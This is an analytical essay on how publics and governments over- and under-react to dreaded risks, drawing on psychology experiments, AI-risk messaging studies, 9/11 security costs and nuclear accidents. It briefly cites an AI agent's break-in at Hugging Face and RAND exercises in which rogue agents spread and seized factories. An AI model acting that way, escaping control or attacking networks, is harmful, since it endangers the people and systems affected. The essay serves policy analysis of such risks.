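### The replication record

The theory behind the shock experiment has a mixed record. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated well-known psychology experiments in a large number of laboratories, including one from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper that tested pleasant outcomes rather than shocks. The theory predicts that an emotionally attractive option becomes relatively more popular when people have only a chance of getting it. Klein and colleagues found a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08,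 where researchers usually call 0.2 small). FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists this as the paper's only replication and records it as a failure.

This does not refute the $7 and $10 figures, which remain unreplicated. But Rottenstreich and Hsee explained the pleasant and unpleasant results by the same mechanism, so a failure to replicate one should lower confidence in the other.

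Psychologists have mostly studied risky choices about money, as *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* points out, so there is less evidence about frightening outcomes. The existing evidence mostly suggests that people make worse decisions about emotionally charged outcomes than about unemotional ones. Makani and colleagues (2024) list several laboratory studies that found this. In one, Pachur and colleagues asked Swiss students how much they would pay to avoid side effects of medication, such as memory loss and diarrhoea, then used each student's prices to build choices with and without the emotional outcomes. This design is better than comparing a shock with $20 because it accounts for how much each person minds the outcome.

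People probably give less weight to probability when an outcome upsets them, but it is hard to say how much less they would give it in a real crisis. The participants decided alone, for themselves, in a few minutes. A minister would have advisers, who might correct the error, but would also be spending other people's money, which might make it worse.

### Reading about a danger and living with it

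In all the experiments on dread so far, researchers told people the odds. But people learn about most everyday risks from experience, which can lead to the opposite mistake.

Hertwig and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between gambles, some of which had a rare outcome. Some participants read the probabilities, while others had to learn them by pressing buttons on a computer to sample outcomes before making their real choice. Those who read the probabilities tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who sampled tended to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely. A 2018 review by Wulff and colleagues found the same gap across many later experiments, although its size depended heavily on the kind of choice.

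Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. Of the people who give it 500 tasks, 95% will never see it misbehave, and they will reasonably feel it is safe. Nearly all the others will see it misbehave once, and if they go by experience alone, they will estimate the risk at one in 500, which is 20 times too high.

Most people have now read about rogue AI, and they or people they know use AI every day without disaster. The reading should make them overestimate the danger and the daily use should make them underestimate it, so the net effect probably differs from person to person. Engineers who have run agents for a year without trouble have much reassuring experience, while someone who knows of rogue agents only from the news has none. This is another reason the people who operate agents could be complacent while the public is alarmed.

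Daily use of chatbots may also be poor preparation for judging newer agents. Someone can ask a chatbot for recipes for years and learn little about what a newer agent with a cloud account will do.

No experiment seems to have tested the gap on rogue AI. The nearest evidence is *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment in which some of 1,041 working-age adults in the UK used generative AI. As the theory would predict, using it made people like the technology more and did not make them feel more at risk. But the study was about automation rather than runaway agents, and one experiment is weak evidence about the effects of years of use. Those who used AI also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so growing comfortable with a technology doesn't necessarily make people want less protection.

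### Frightening messages about AI

Some critics say that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harm AI already does. If so, fear of rogue agents would lead to a misdirected response. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested whether such warnings distract people, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the UK. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

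The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result. There was no such drop in the next experiment, which had 4,800 participants. People still thought the present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

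Concern about catastrophe therefore doesn't seem to displace people's other worries, though it could still leave legislatures with less time for other bills. Participants also rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, as roughly equal to the impact of harms such as bias and misinformation. Taken literally, these ratings show extreme payoff neglect, but they may only reflect a tendency to give high scores freely on a ten-point scale.

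Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, which may not lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against each other, so the last-placed ones may still have some effect. But the result counts against the idea that dread turns directly into political pressure, and Trippenbach and colleagues had reason to hope for the opposite, because they want the public to mobilise against AI risks, including extinction. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to connect a runaway AI with their own lives.

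A real incident may make the connection easier. In late July 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, played a script about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies were worried. This persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August the firm replaced that passage with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), catastrophic risk then stopped sounding like scaremongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they began mentioning films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

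Engagious also changed other parts of the script and reports no sample size or control group, so we can't tell how large the effect was. Its direction is what the availability heuristic would predict. Most of these people didn't know that an AI agent had hacked another company weeks earlier. In the first round, participants supported specific rules, including tests of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so people may support moderate precautions without much fear.

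Arguments can also raise people's estimates of AI risk without an incident, at least among newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked attendees, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%, but the mean rose by only six points and 61% of people did not change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

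Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an event with that title. Still, the pattern matches the idea that descriptions most affect people who know little about a subject.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, found a similar pattern in two experiments on other policy risks. They built an AI system that helped people write a story about their own lives after an imagined event. In one experiment, with 894 people, the event was a cyberattack on satellites, which is a fair stand-in for a rogue-agent crisis because networks fail and few people have thought about it. Writing the story raised support for protecting satellites by about half a standard deviation more than reading an expert's scenario did, a moderate effect. In the other experiment, on cuts to science funding, the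 gain was only 0.16 standard deviations, although the stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger shift on satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also changed the questions between the two experiments, which may explain part of the difference. If polarisation explains all of it, vivid stories about rogue agents will change the most minds before the political parties take sides.

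### A missing experiment

None of these studies asked people to pay a stated price for safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) came a little closer. It reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features.

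People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. Respondents with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs preferred it less strongly. The people who would decide on a shutdown mostly have similar backgrounds, so they may be less inclined to order one than the public would like.

However, "innovation" is vague, which makes it easier to give up than next week's wages. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) named a more definite sacrifice and still found majority support for stricter rules, but the harm from falling behind China is also hard to estimate.

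No published experiment appears to have told people what a shutdown after an AI incident would cost and asked whether they would support it. Researchers could easily run one. They could describe the $2 billion cloud closure from the earlier example, which breaks even at a 4% chance of disaster, explain which services would fail, and tell different groups that the chance was 0.5%, 4% or 20%. If 70% of people supported the closure at every probability, the public would be ready to over-respond to small risks, while if only 30% did, it would be ready to under-respond to large ones. We can't tell from present evidence which is the case, because either public would probably say that it is worried about AI and wants more safety.

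### Officials in imaginary emergencies

Crisis exercises put people in the position of decision-makers. Smith and colleagues ran four in 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In a two-hour session, they advised the president on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody yet knew who was behind it. After a week of game time, the players learned that rogue AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world and taking control of factories.

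Players in all four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted that the government could do it. They asked which systems were most at risk, what to unplug first, and what the wider effects on society would be. The possibility of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

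Two groups discussed how the public might react. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Smith and colleagues did not judge whether the players were too slow or too drastic, and the scenario could hardly have shown over-response. By the second half, players knew that the danger was real, global and growing. With p close to 1 and L enormous, almost any measure that works is worth taking. An exercise could reveal over-response only if some groups faced a false alarm, or an agent that broke into one company and then stopped. Players also did not suffer the downsides of the measures they recommended. Girven, who works on the RAND series, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios about advanced AI, so RAND has had many chances to vary the story.

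The players' questions suggest a cause of error that has little to do with fear. The players wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running, but didn't know which systems those were or whether anyone could switch them off separately. An official in that position can choose only a very small response or a very large one. Two equally calm officials with the same estimate of the danger could make opposite mistakes because nobody had prepared anything in between.

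Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France were more hesitant in a different exercise. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 15 to 20 officials in each country played Cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using an AI model. Because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis, the officials spent time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding. The government in the exercise had publicly funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The government also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was.

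Criminals, not a rogue agent, directed the attacks, but a rogue agent would raise the same questions about when to act and whether to trust the developer. The American players turned to shutdowns in a story that opened with 26 deaths, while the Europeans debated whether a spreading crime wave was a crisis. The scenarios differed in too many other ways to prove that the deaths caused the different responses. Running the same story with and without the deaths would be an inexpensive way to test this.

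## Security spending and travel after the September 11 attacks

The people in those experiments and exercises did not have to live with the consequences of their decisions, but a frightened United States did after hijackers killed about 3,000 people there on September 11, 2001. Researchers have since tried to measure those consequences, and their results are the strongest evidence that governments and the public can overreact to a danger they dread. The years before the attacks are nearly as good an example of underreaction.

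### A trillion dollars in ten years

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, estimated that the United States increased its direct spending on domestic security by a total of $690 billion (in 2010 dollars) in the decade after the attacks. Just over half was federal homeland security money, and the rest came from intelligence agencies, states and cities, and private companies. Airport delays, terrorism insurance, extra road deaths and lost economic output cost another $417 billion. These estimates exclude the costs of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

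In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, assessed whether the increase in government security spending was worthwhile. They counted only that increase, which was about $75 billion a year by the end of the decade. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public removed 45% of the risk of terrorism, and that the new spending removed another 50%. They consider the 50% figure generous, because governments usually adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first.

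They then asked how many attacks a year there would have to be, without any security, for the new spending to pay for itself. This uses the break-even formula, C ÷ (e × L), but gives a number of attacks per year instead of a probability. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 cost about $500 million, including the business the city lost during the manhunt. For attacks of that size, the new spending would break even at $75 billion ÷ (0.5 × $0.5 billion) = 300 attacks a year.

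| Kind of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

Any mixture of attacks that caused $150 billion of damage a year would meet the threshold. Actual attacks have fallen far short of that. In the 12 years after September 11, Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. The plotters' aims ranged from bringing down the Brooklyn Bridge to setting off a grenade in a rubbish bin.

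A single measure can be much better value than the spending as a whole. The FBI spent about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If this removed 90% of the risk, it would break even at 3 ÷ (0.9 × 200) = 1/60, or one attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. If it removed only 50%, it would break even at one every 33 years. Many reasonable people would accept either figure. Mueller and Stewart also think that hardened cockpit doors are worth the money. But they judge that air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, add almost nothing to other measures.

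Officials neglected the probability of an attack even though they had plenty of time to consider it. Mueller and Stewart report that the Department of Homeland Security often ranked possible targets on a 100-point scale, with up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. The department added the two scores when it should have multiplied them, so a target could get 80 points with no chance of an attack. This counts against the hope that advisers would correct a frightened minister's probability neglect.

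Judged by what people knew at the time, this spending was probably not an over-response at first. In 2001 intelligence agencies thought there might be 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, and New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, later recalled that every security expert expected "dozens and dozens" of similar attacks. If they had been right, $75 billion a year would have been a bargain. But by 2005 the FBI had searched for years without finding any true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the country, and the spending continued. The case that it was an over-response is therefore much stronger for 2010 than for 2001.

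### Driving instead of flying

Ordinary people also overreacted, and some may have died as a result. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that Americans who were afraid to fly had driven instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he tested this with government data on flights, traffic and crashes. Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier. Before the attacks, traffic on rural interstate highways, which carry much long-distance driving, was growing by about 1% a year. In the last three months of 2001, this traffic was 5.2% higher than a year earlier, and it took about a year to return to normal.

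Gigerenzer then compared the number of fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine to each average because crashes in 2001 were already slightly above average before the attacks. The number was above the average in all 12 months from October 2001 to September 2002. The excess was 1,505 fatal crashes, or about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

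In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated 344 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in total, using a statistical model that allowed for time trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. Their estimate changed considerably between drafts. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported a figure of 1,200 from an early version, while Mueller and Stewart cite 2,300.

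Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected road deaths for late 2001 from trends in the earlier months of 2000 and 2001. The actual number was 1,018 higher than they projected, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004).

| Study | Extra deaths, October to December 2001 | Extra deaths in total | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
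| Gigerenzer | about 340 | 1,595 in 12 months | Average of the previous five years, slightly adjusted |
| Sivak and Flannagan | 1,018 | Covered three months only | Projection from earlier months of 2000 and 2001 |
| Blalock and colleagues | about 1,030 | about 2,170 | Model with trends, weather and road conditions |

The totals differ partly because the studies cover different lengths of time, but even for the same three months the highest estimate is three times the lowest. The rest of the difference comes from what each study treats as normal. A five-year average smooths out odd years but misses recent trends. A projection from one or two years follows the trend, but if the autumn of 2000 was unusually safe, it would make the autumn of 2001 look worse than it was.

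The studies disagree more seriously about who died and why, and nobody knows how many of the dead would otherwise have flown. Sivak and Flannagan found the largest increase on local roads, which accounted for 45% of the extra deaths. If the cause was people driving instead of flying, most of those deaths should have been on highways. On rural interstates, people drove about 4% more than expected, but deaths rose by only 1%. Pedestrians and cyclists made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths, and few of them can have been making trips they would otherwise have flown. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a published critique, questions whether national totals can support any conclusion about individuals.

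Road deaths very probably rose after the attacks, since three different methods found an increase. It is much less certain how many of the additional deaths were due to fear of flying, and "six times the passengers on the planes" is best treated as a rough upper estimate of that number.

Fear also causes deaths in this way only if people turn to a dangerous alternative. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for about two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found no rise in fatal road accidents. Highway traffic fell. Gigerenzer suggests that this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism. By the same logic, the harm from a panic about AI agents would depend on what people used instead. A hospital could switch off a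 scheduling agent fairly safely if it had kept its old system, but not if it had dismissed everyone who knew how to run that system.

### The cost of queues

Some people stopped flying because of airport security rather than fear of terrorism. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) separates the two effects. The new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced baggage screening at different airports at different times in 2002, so the paper compares airports that had it with airports that didn't. It also compares passengers who started their journey at an airport with passengers who were only changing planes there and did not have to go through screening.

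Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6% and, at the 50 busiest airports, by about 16% on short trips, where driving was easiest. It had no effect on the number of connecting passengers. Blalock and colleagues estimate that in the last quarter of 2002 the screening led to 3.2 million fewer trips, $1.1 billion in lost airline revenue and 129 extra road deaths.

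The 6% estimate is much more reliable than the estimate of 129 deaths. Blalock and colleagues calculated the deaths by assuming 15 road deaths for every million flights not taken. That rate comes from their own earlier work on September 11, so any error in it also affects the 129. They also seem to have applied the 6% to passengers at all airports, although Atlanta and others had not yet started screening bags. Mueller and Stewart use 500 road deaths a year from airport delays, which is close to four times 129, but Blalock and colleagues expected passengers to return gradually as airports got better at screening.

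### Attacks that nobody can count

Perhaps there were so few attacks because the spending worked, but it is hard to tell from the number of attacks alone. The economist Robert Hahn described the same problem in *The Economics of Airline Safety and Security* (1997). Crimes against civil aviation worldwide had fallen from 120 to 24 a year in five years, which could mean that better security had deterred criminals or that there were fewer criminals.

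Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined terrorist who finds one target well guarded can easily pick another, since a country is full of shops and crowds. They add that there were few plots in the months right after September 11, before most of the new measures were working. They also doubt that there were many secret successes, because the police have usually publicized the plots they foil. The journalist Dana Priest asked officials who spoke of undisclosed plots for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Finally, they argue that the claim that only incompetent terrorists get caught doesn't explain why the clever ones did nothing for more than ten years.

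These replies don't prove that deterrence was small. The public was most alert in the months after September 11, and a group abroad that gives up on attacking the United States leaves no trace in American police files. But the break-even calculation already counts a deterred attack as a prevented one. To justify the whole $75 billion, deterrence would have to stop about 150 attacks a year on the scale of the Boston bombing before anyone attempts them, and no evidence suggests that it does.

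A better objection is that there is a small chance of a far worse attack. Suppose there was a 5% chance each year of a nuclear explosion at Grand Central Station that would cause $5 trillion in losses. Even if the added spending prevented only 45% of the risk, as their earlier paper assumed, its expected benefit would be 0.05 × 0.45 × $5 trillion = $112.5 billion a year, well above the cost. At a 1% chance, the benefit would be $22.5 billion a year, which is still below the cost.

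Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who worries about a nuclear bomb should spend the money on stopping nuclear bombs. Most of the homeland security budget went on much smaller threats, and confiscating passengers' toiletries does little to stop an attack with stolen plutonium. I think they are right about terrorism, but the danger of a far worse attack remains, so part of the over-response was a response to the wrong threats.

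Rogue agents may be harder to divide up this way, because the same stolen password could lead to a nuisance or a disaster.

Reassuring the public also has value. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested counting a death from terrorism as twice as bad as other deaths, partly because such deaths frighten everybody else. This would add little to the estimated loss from September 11, since lost lives made up only $20 billion of the $200 billion. But deaths and injuries were nearly the whole loss at Fort Hood, so the change would roughly halve the break-even number for attacks like it, to about 750 a year.

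A better argument for reassurance is that most of the $200 billion was lost output, some of it because people stopped travelling. A measure that got them back on planes could pay for itself even if it stopped no terrorists. Surveys found that passengers felt safer after the TSA took over, but Blalock and colleagues found that baggage screening drove away more passengers than it attracted at the airports that introduced it. Their comparison between airports can't rule out a benefit, because it would not detect a nationwide rise in confidence that increased traffic at every airport.

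*Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) argues that it is acceptable for ordinary people to let emotion overwhelm analysis, but not for officials. It also points out that officials caused much of the public's fear. In 2004 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, announced that al-Qaeda's arrangements for a major attack were 90% complete, but no such attack came. A government that issues warnings like that and then buys scanners to calm people down is spending money to reduce fear it helped to cause.

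### Too little before, too much after

In July 1995, US intelligence agencies predicted in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, that terrorists would attack on American soil and that the danger would grow. They named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable, according to the 9/11 Commission's chapter *Foresight — and Hindsight*. Yet terrorism was not the overriding security concern under either Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, according to Fox News's summary of the commission's findings. The commission noted that the attackers were too few to fill a platoon, and blamed failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

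This looks worse in hindsight than it was, because the same estimate also listed power grids and sports arenas, and nobody could have guarded everything on the list. But some precautions were cheap. Airlines could have fitted stronger cockpit doors, and a modest chance of a serious hijacking would have justified them.

The government had already acted on aviation security before 2001. When TWA flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb, though the FBI later all but ruled out terrorism. The Clinton administration tightened airport security at once, and a White House commission proposed 20 further measures after 45 days. Hahn calculated that a half-hour delay for every passenger would cost about $8.7 billion a year. Sabotage of American airliners had killed an average of 21 people a year since 1982, so even if security prevented every such death, it would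 cost about $400 million per life saved. The delays would also cause about 60 extra road deaths a year.

Four years later, the September 11 attacks killed about 140 times that yearly average. Hahn had acknowledged that terrorism might increase dramatically, but the calculation still shows that a historical average can badly underestimate a new danger. The attacks didn't prove the commission right, because the government had prepared for a repeat of an earlier kind of attack. The commission's most expensive proposals were aimed at bombs in checked luggage, and Hahn had warned that matching bags to passengers would not stop an attacker who was willing to die.

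Congress created the TSA within ten weeks of September 11, and by the end of 2002 the agency had hired 56,000 screeners, compared with about 16,200 at American airports before the attacks. Much of this response has outlasted the fear. The TSA is now 25 years old. The Department of Homeland Security's budget was roughly $31 billion in its first full year, and the Trump administration has requested $118 billion for 2027, according to The Sentinel's *25 years after 9/11* (2026). These figures overstate the growth in counterterrorism spending, because the department combined 22 agencies, many of which do other work. In Rahmanan's *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026), Bruce Schneier, the security expert who coined the term "security theater", says the most important improvements since 2001 are still the cockpit doors and passengers who know to fight back.

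This sequence fits the theories of availability and blame better than any theory that predicts only over-response or only under-response. Officials gave the danger too little weight before they had an example of it, then gave it too much weight for too long after the attacks.

### What a rogue agent would have in common with the hijackers

A large response to the September 11 attacks was not inevitable. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, Ronald Reagan made some speeches, withdrew the troops and won re-election the next year. After a bomb killed 187 Americans on a plane over Lockerbie in 1988, the government relied mainly on patient police work. Mueller and Stewart conclude that voters often accept restraint. But those attacks happened abroad and killed far fewer people than the September 11 attacks. A rogue agent incident would share only some of the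 conditions that led to the large response in 2001.

The September 11 attacks killed thousands of people in one morning, on live television. The agent that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody. An agent that disabled hospitals could kill as many people as the attacks did, but the incident could be much less vivid. The deaths would probably be spread across different places and several weeks, and doctors might argue about which ones the agent had caused.

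After the September 11 attacks, people could hate the hijackers and al-Qaeda, which had sent them, and governments could hunt down its members. Nobody can punish an AI agent, so much of the anger would fall on the company that built it, or on a foreign country if the company was foreign. In 2005 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, was still "very concerned about what we are not seeing" of al-Qaeda, and officials could have the same worry about a rogue agent. If it had copied itself, they could search for years, find nothing and still be unable to say that it was gone, which would help to keep an over-response going.

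The extra $75 billion a year in security spending came to about $240 for each American, mostly through taxes. Passengers paid a security fee of $2.50 per flight and stood in longer queues. Because the burden was spread so thinly, few people had a reason to campaign against it. The cost of defending computer networks against rogue agents would be spread just as thinly. By contrast, a halt to AI development would mostly hurt a handful of companies and their investors, and closing a cloud region would, within hours, hurt the businesses that relied on it.

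The security measures met little organised opposition. Airlines complained about lost customers, but the government took over passenger screening and charged each airline a fee based on what it had paid for screening in 2000. It is hard to imagine a similar bargain that would make AI developers content to stop training models, and they would have the money and the motive to resist.

The two conditions about cost and opposition could hold for one government response to a rogue agent and fail for another. New agencies, monitoring and security contracts could grow for decades, as they did after 2001, because their costs are spread widely and the contractors would want them to continue. A long halt to AI development would need a death toll closer to that of September 11 to overcome the opposition, and even then AI companies would immediately lobby to end it.

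## Nuclear power and child abduction

The history of nuclear power seems to show that an incident doesn't have to be very deadly to halt a rich industry. In 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted and killed nobody, yet many people believe the accident stopped Americans from building reactors for 30 years. If they are right, a rogue agent that hurt nobody might do the same to AI development. Fear of child abduction led to alerts, registries and new laws, and probably made parents keep their children closer to home, but it didn't shut anything down.

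### What Three Mile Island stopped

On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island lost its cooling water and overheated. It was the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power history, but the radiation it released had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

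A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would cause less than one case of cancer. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. One millirem (0.00001 sieverts) each for 2 million people adds up to 20 sieverts. Regulators usually assume about 0.05 fatal cancers per sievert, which implies about one death. Around 400,000 of the same 2 million people would die of cancer anyway.

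Zeckhauser and Sunstein are mostly wrong to say that this accident changed opinion enough to end the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. They also say that the coal and oil plants built instead surely did far more damage to people's health. If both claims were right, the reaction to the accident would be an extreme over-response.

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident. They ordered about 40 in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and later cancelled every one they had ordered since 1975. Electricity demand was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing far more than planned. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) points out that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

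Utilities afterwards finished dozens of reactors that they had already started, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985. Its owner closed it in 2019, 15 years before its licence was due to expire. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand among the reasons for the decline of American nuclear power.

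The accident may still have prevented a recovery. The other 60% of cancellations came later, and the NRC tightened its supervision, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1979 and 2012. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet and held back innovation. They estimate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by replacing fossil fuels. But their baseline is an old goal of 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, which the utilities had in practice abandoned by the mid-1970s. Their figure is better read as the number of deaths from not having a huge nuclear industry than as the number from the fear that followed one accident.

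Part of the response was also clearly worthwhile. The NRC required better operator training, control rooms that were easier to understand, and proper emergency plans. These measures addressed what had gone wrong, since the operators had misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water.

The accident therefore hurt an industry that was already losing customers. AI developers would be harder to stop while customers and investors want what they sell. If an incident came during a slump, when companies were already cancelling data centres for financial reasons, people might later think fear caused a halt that would have happened anyway.

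### The case for caution

Seven years after Three Mile Island, a reactor exploded and burned at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Radiation sickness killed 28 workers and firefighters within months, and the authorities moved about 350,000 people from their homes. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the three worst-affected countries, projected that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most heavily exposed people. Projections for the whole of Europe are several times higher, but they are made by multiplying tiny doses by hundreds of millions of people, so nobody can check them against death records.

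Anyone who judged nuclear power in 1985 by its record of civilian deaths would have missed the risk of an accident like Chernobyl, which happened the next year. Defenders of the industry reply that the Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous design and lacked the kind of strong containment building that limited the release at Three Mile Island. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from a Western accident, but it doesn't show how often accidents will happen, and experts have only a handful of severe accidents from which to estimate that.

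Nuclear waste is a weaker argument for closing reactors early. It stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries still have no permanent place to put it. But a country that has run reactors for 40 years needs such a place whether or not it runs them for another ten.

The strongest evidence for caution comes from the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where the operator did too little. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company ordered more research and left the plant as it was. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami of about that height flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Waterproof rooms for the generators, or spare generators uphill, would have cost very little compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the accident has cost.

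### Germany swaps reactors for coal

Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, and fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of the country. A government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the deadline into the 2030s. After Fukushima, about 250,000 people joined protests, and Merkel took eight of the 17 reactors offline almost immediately. By May 2011 the government had restored the 2022 deadline.

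Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what this decision cost. The economics of German reactors had not changed in March 2011, so the closures are unusually good evidence of what a scare can do by itself. But Germany was also rapidly building wind and solar power, so simply comparing the years before and after would mix up the effects of the two policies.

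Their solution was to model the power stations one by one. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of each plant. The model then predicted how much each plant would have produced in every hour from 2010 to 2017 with the closures and without them. The 2020 working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), gives these average changes for each year of the phase-out:

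| Source of electricity | Change caused by the closures | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 terawatt-hours | −38% |
| Hard coal | +28.5 terawatt-hours | +32% |
| Net imports | +10.2 terawatt-hours | +37% |
| Natural gas | +8.3 terawatt-hours | +26% |

Coal smoke contains fine particles and gases that cause heart and lung disease. The working paper estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a full cost of $12 billion a year, including higher operating costs and climate damage. The published version estimates a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths.

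The estimate depends heavily on how one counts and values the deaths. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the annual cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. They valued each life at $7.9 million, while one official estimate for Germany is about $3 million. Even so, the closures were not worth the cost under any of their alternative assumptions.

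The break-even formula shows how large the gap is. The working paper assumes that the closures brought each shutdown forward by ten years, so they affected the 21 years from 2011 to 2032. At €3 billion to €8 billion a year, that is €63 billion to €168 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima is about $750 billion, or roughly €660 billion. For the closures to break even, the chance of such an accident in Germany during those years would have to be between 10% and 25%. (With the older $12 billion figure, it was one in three.)

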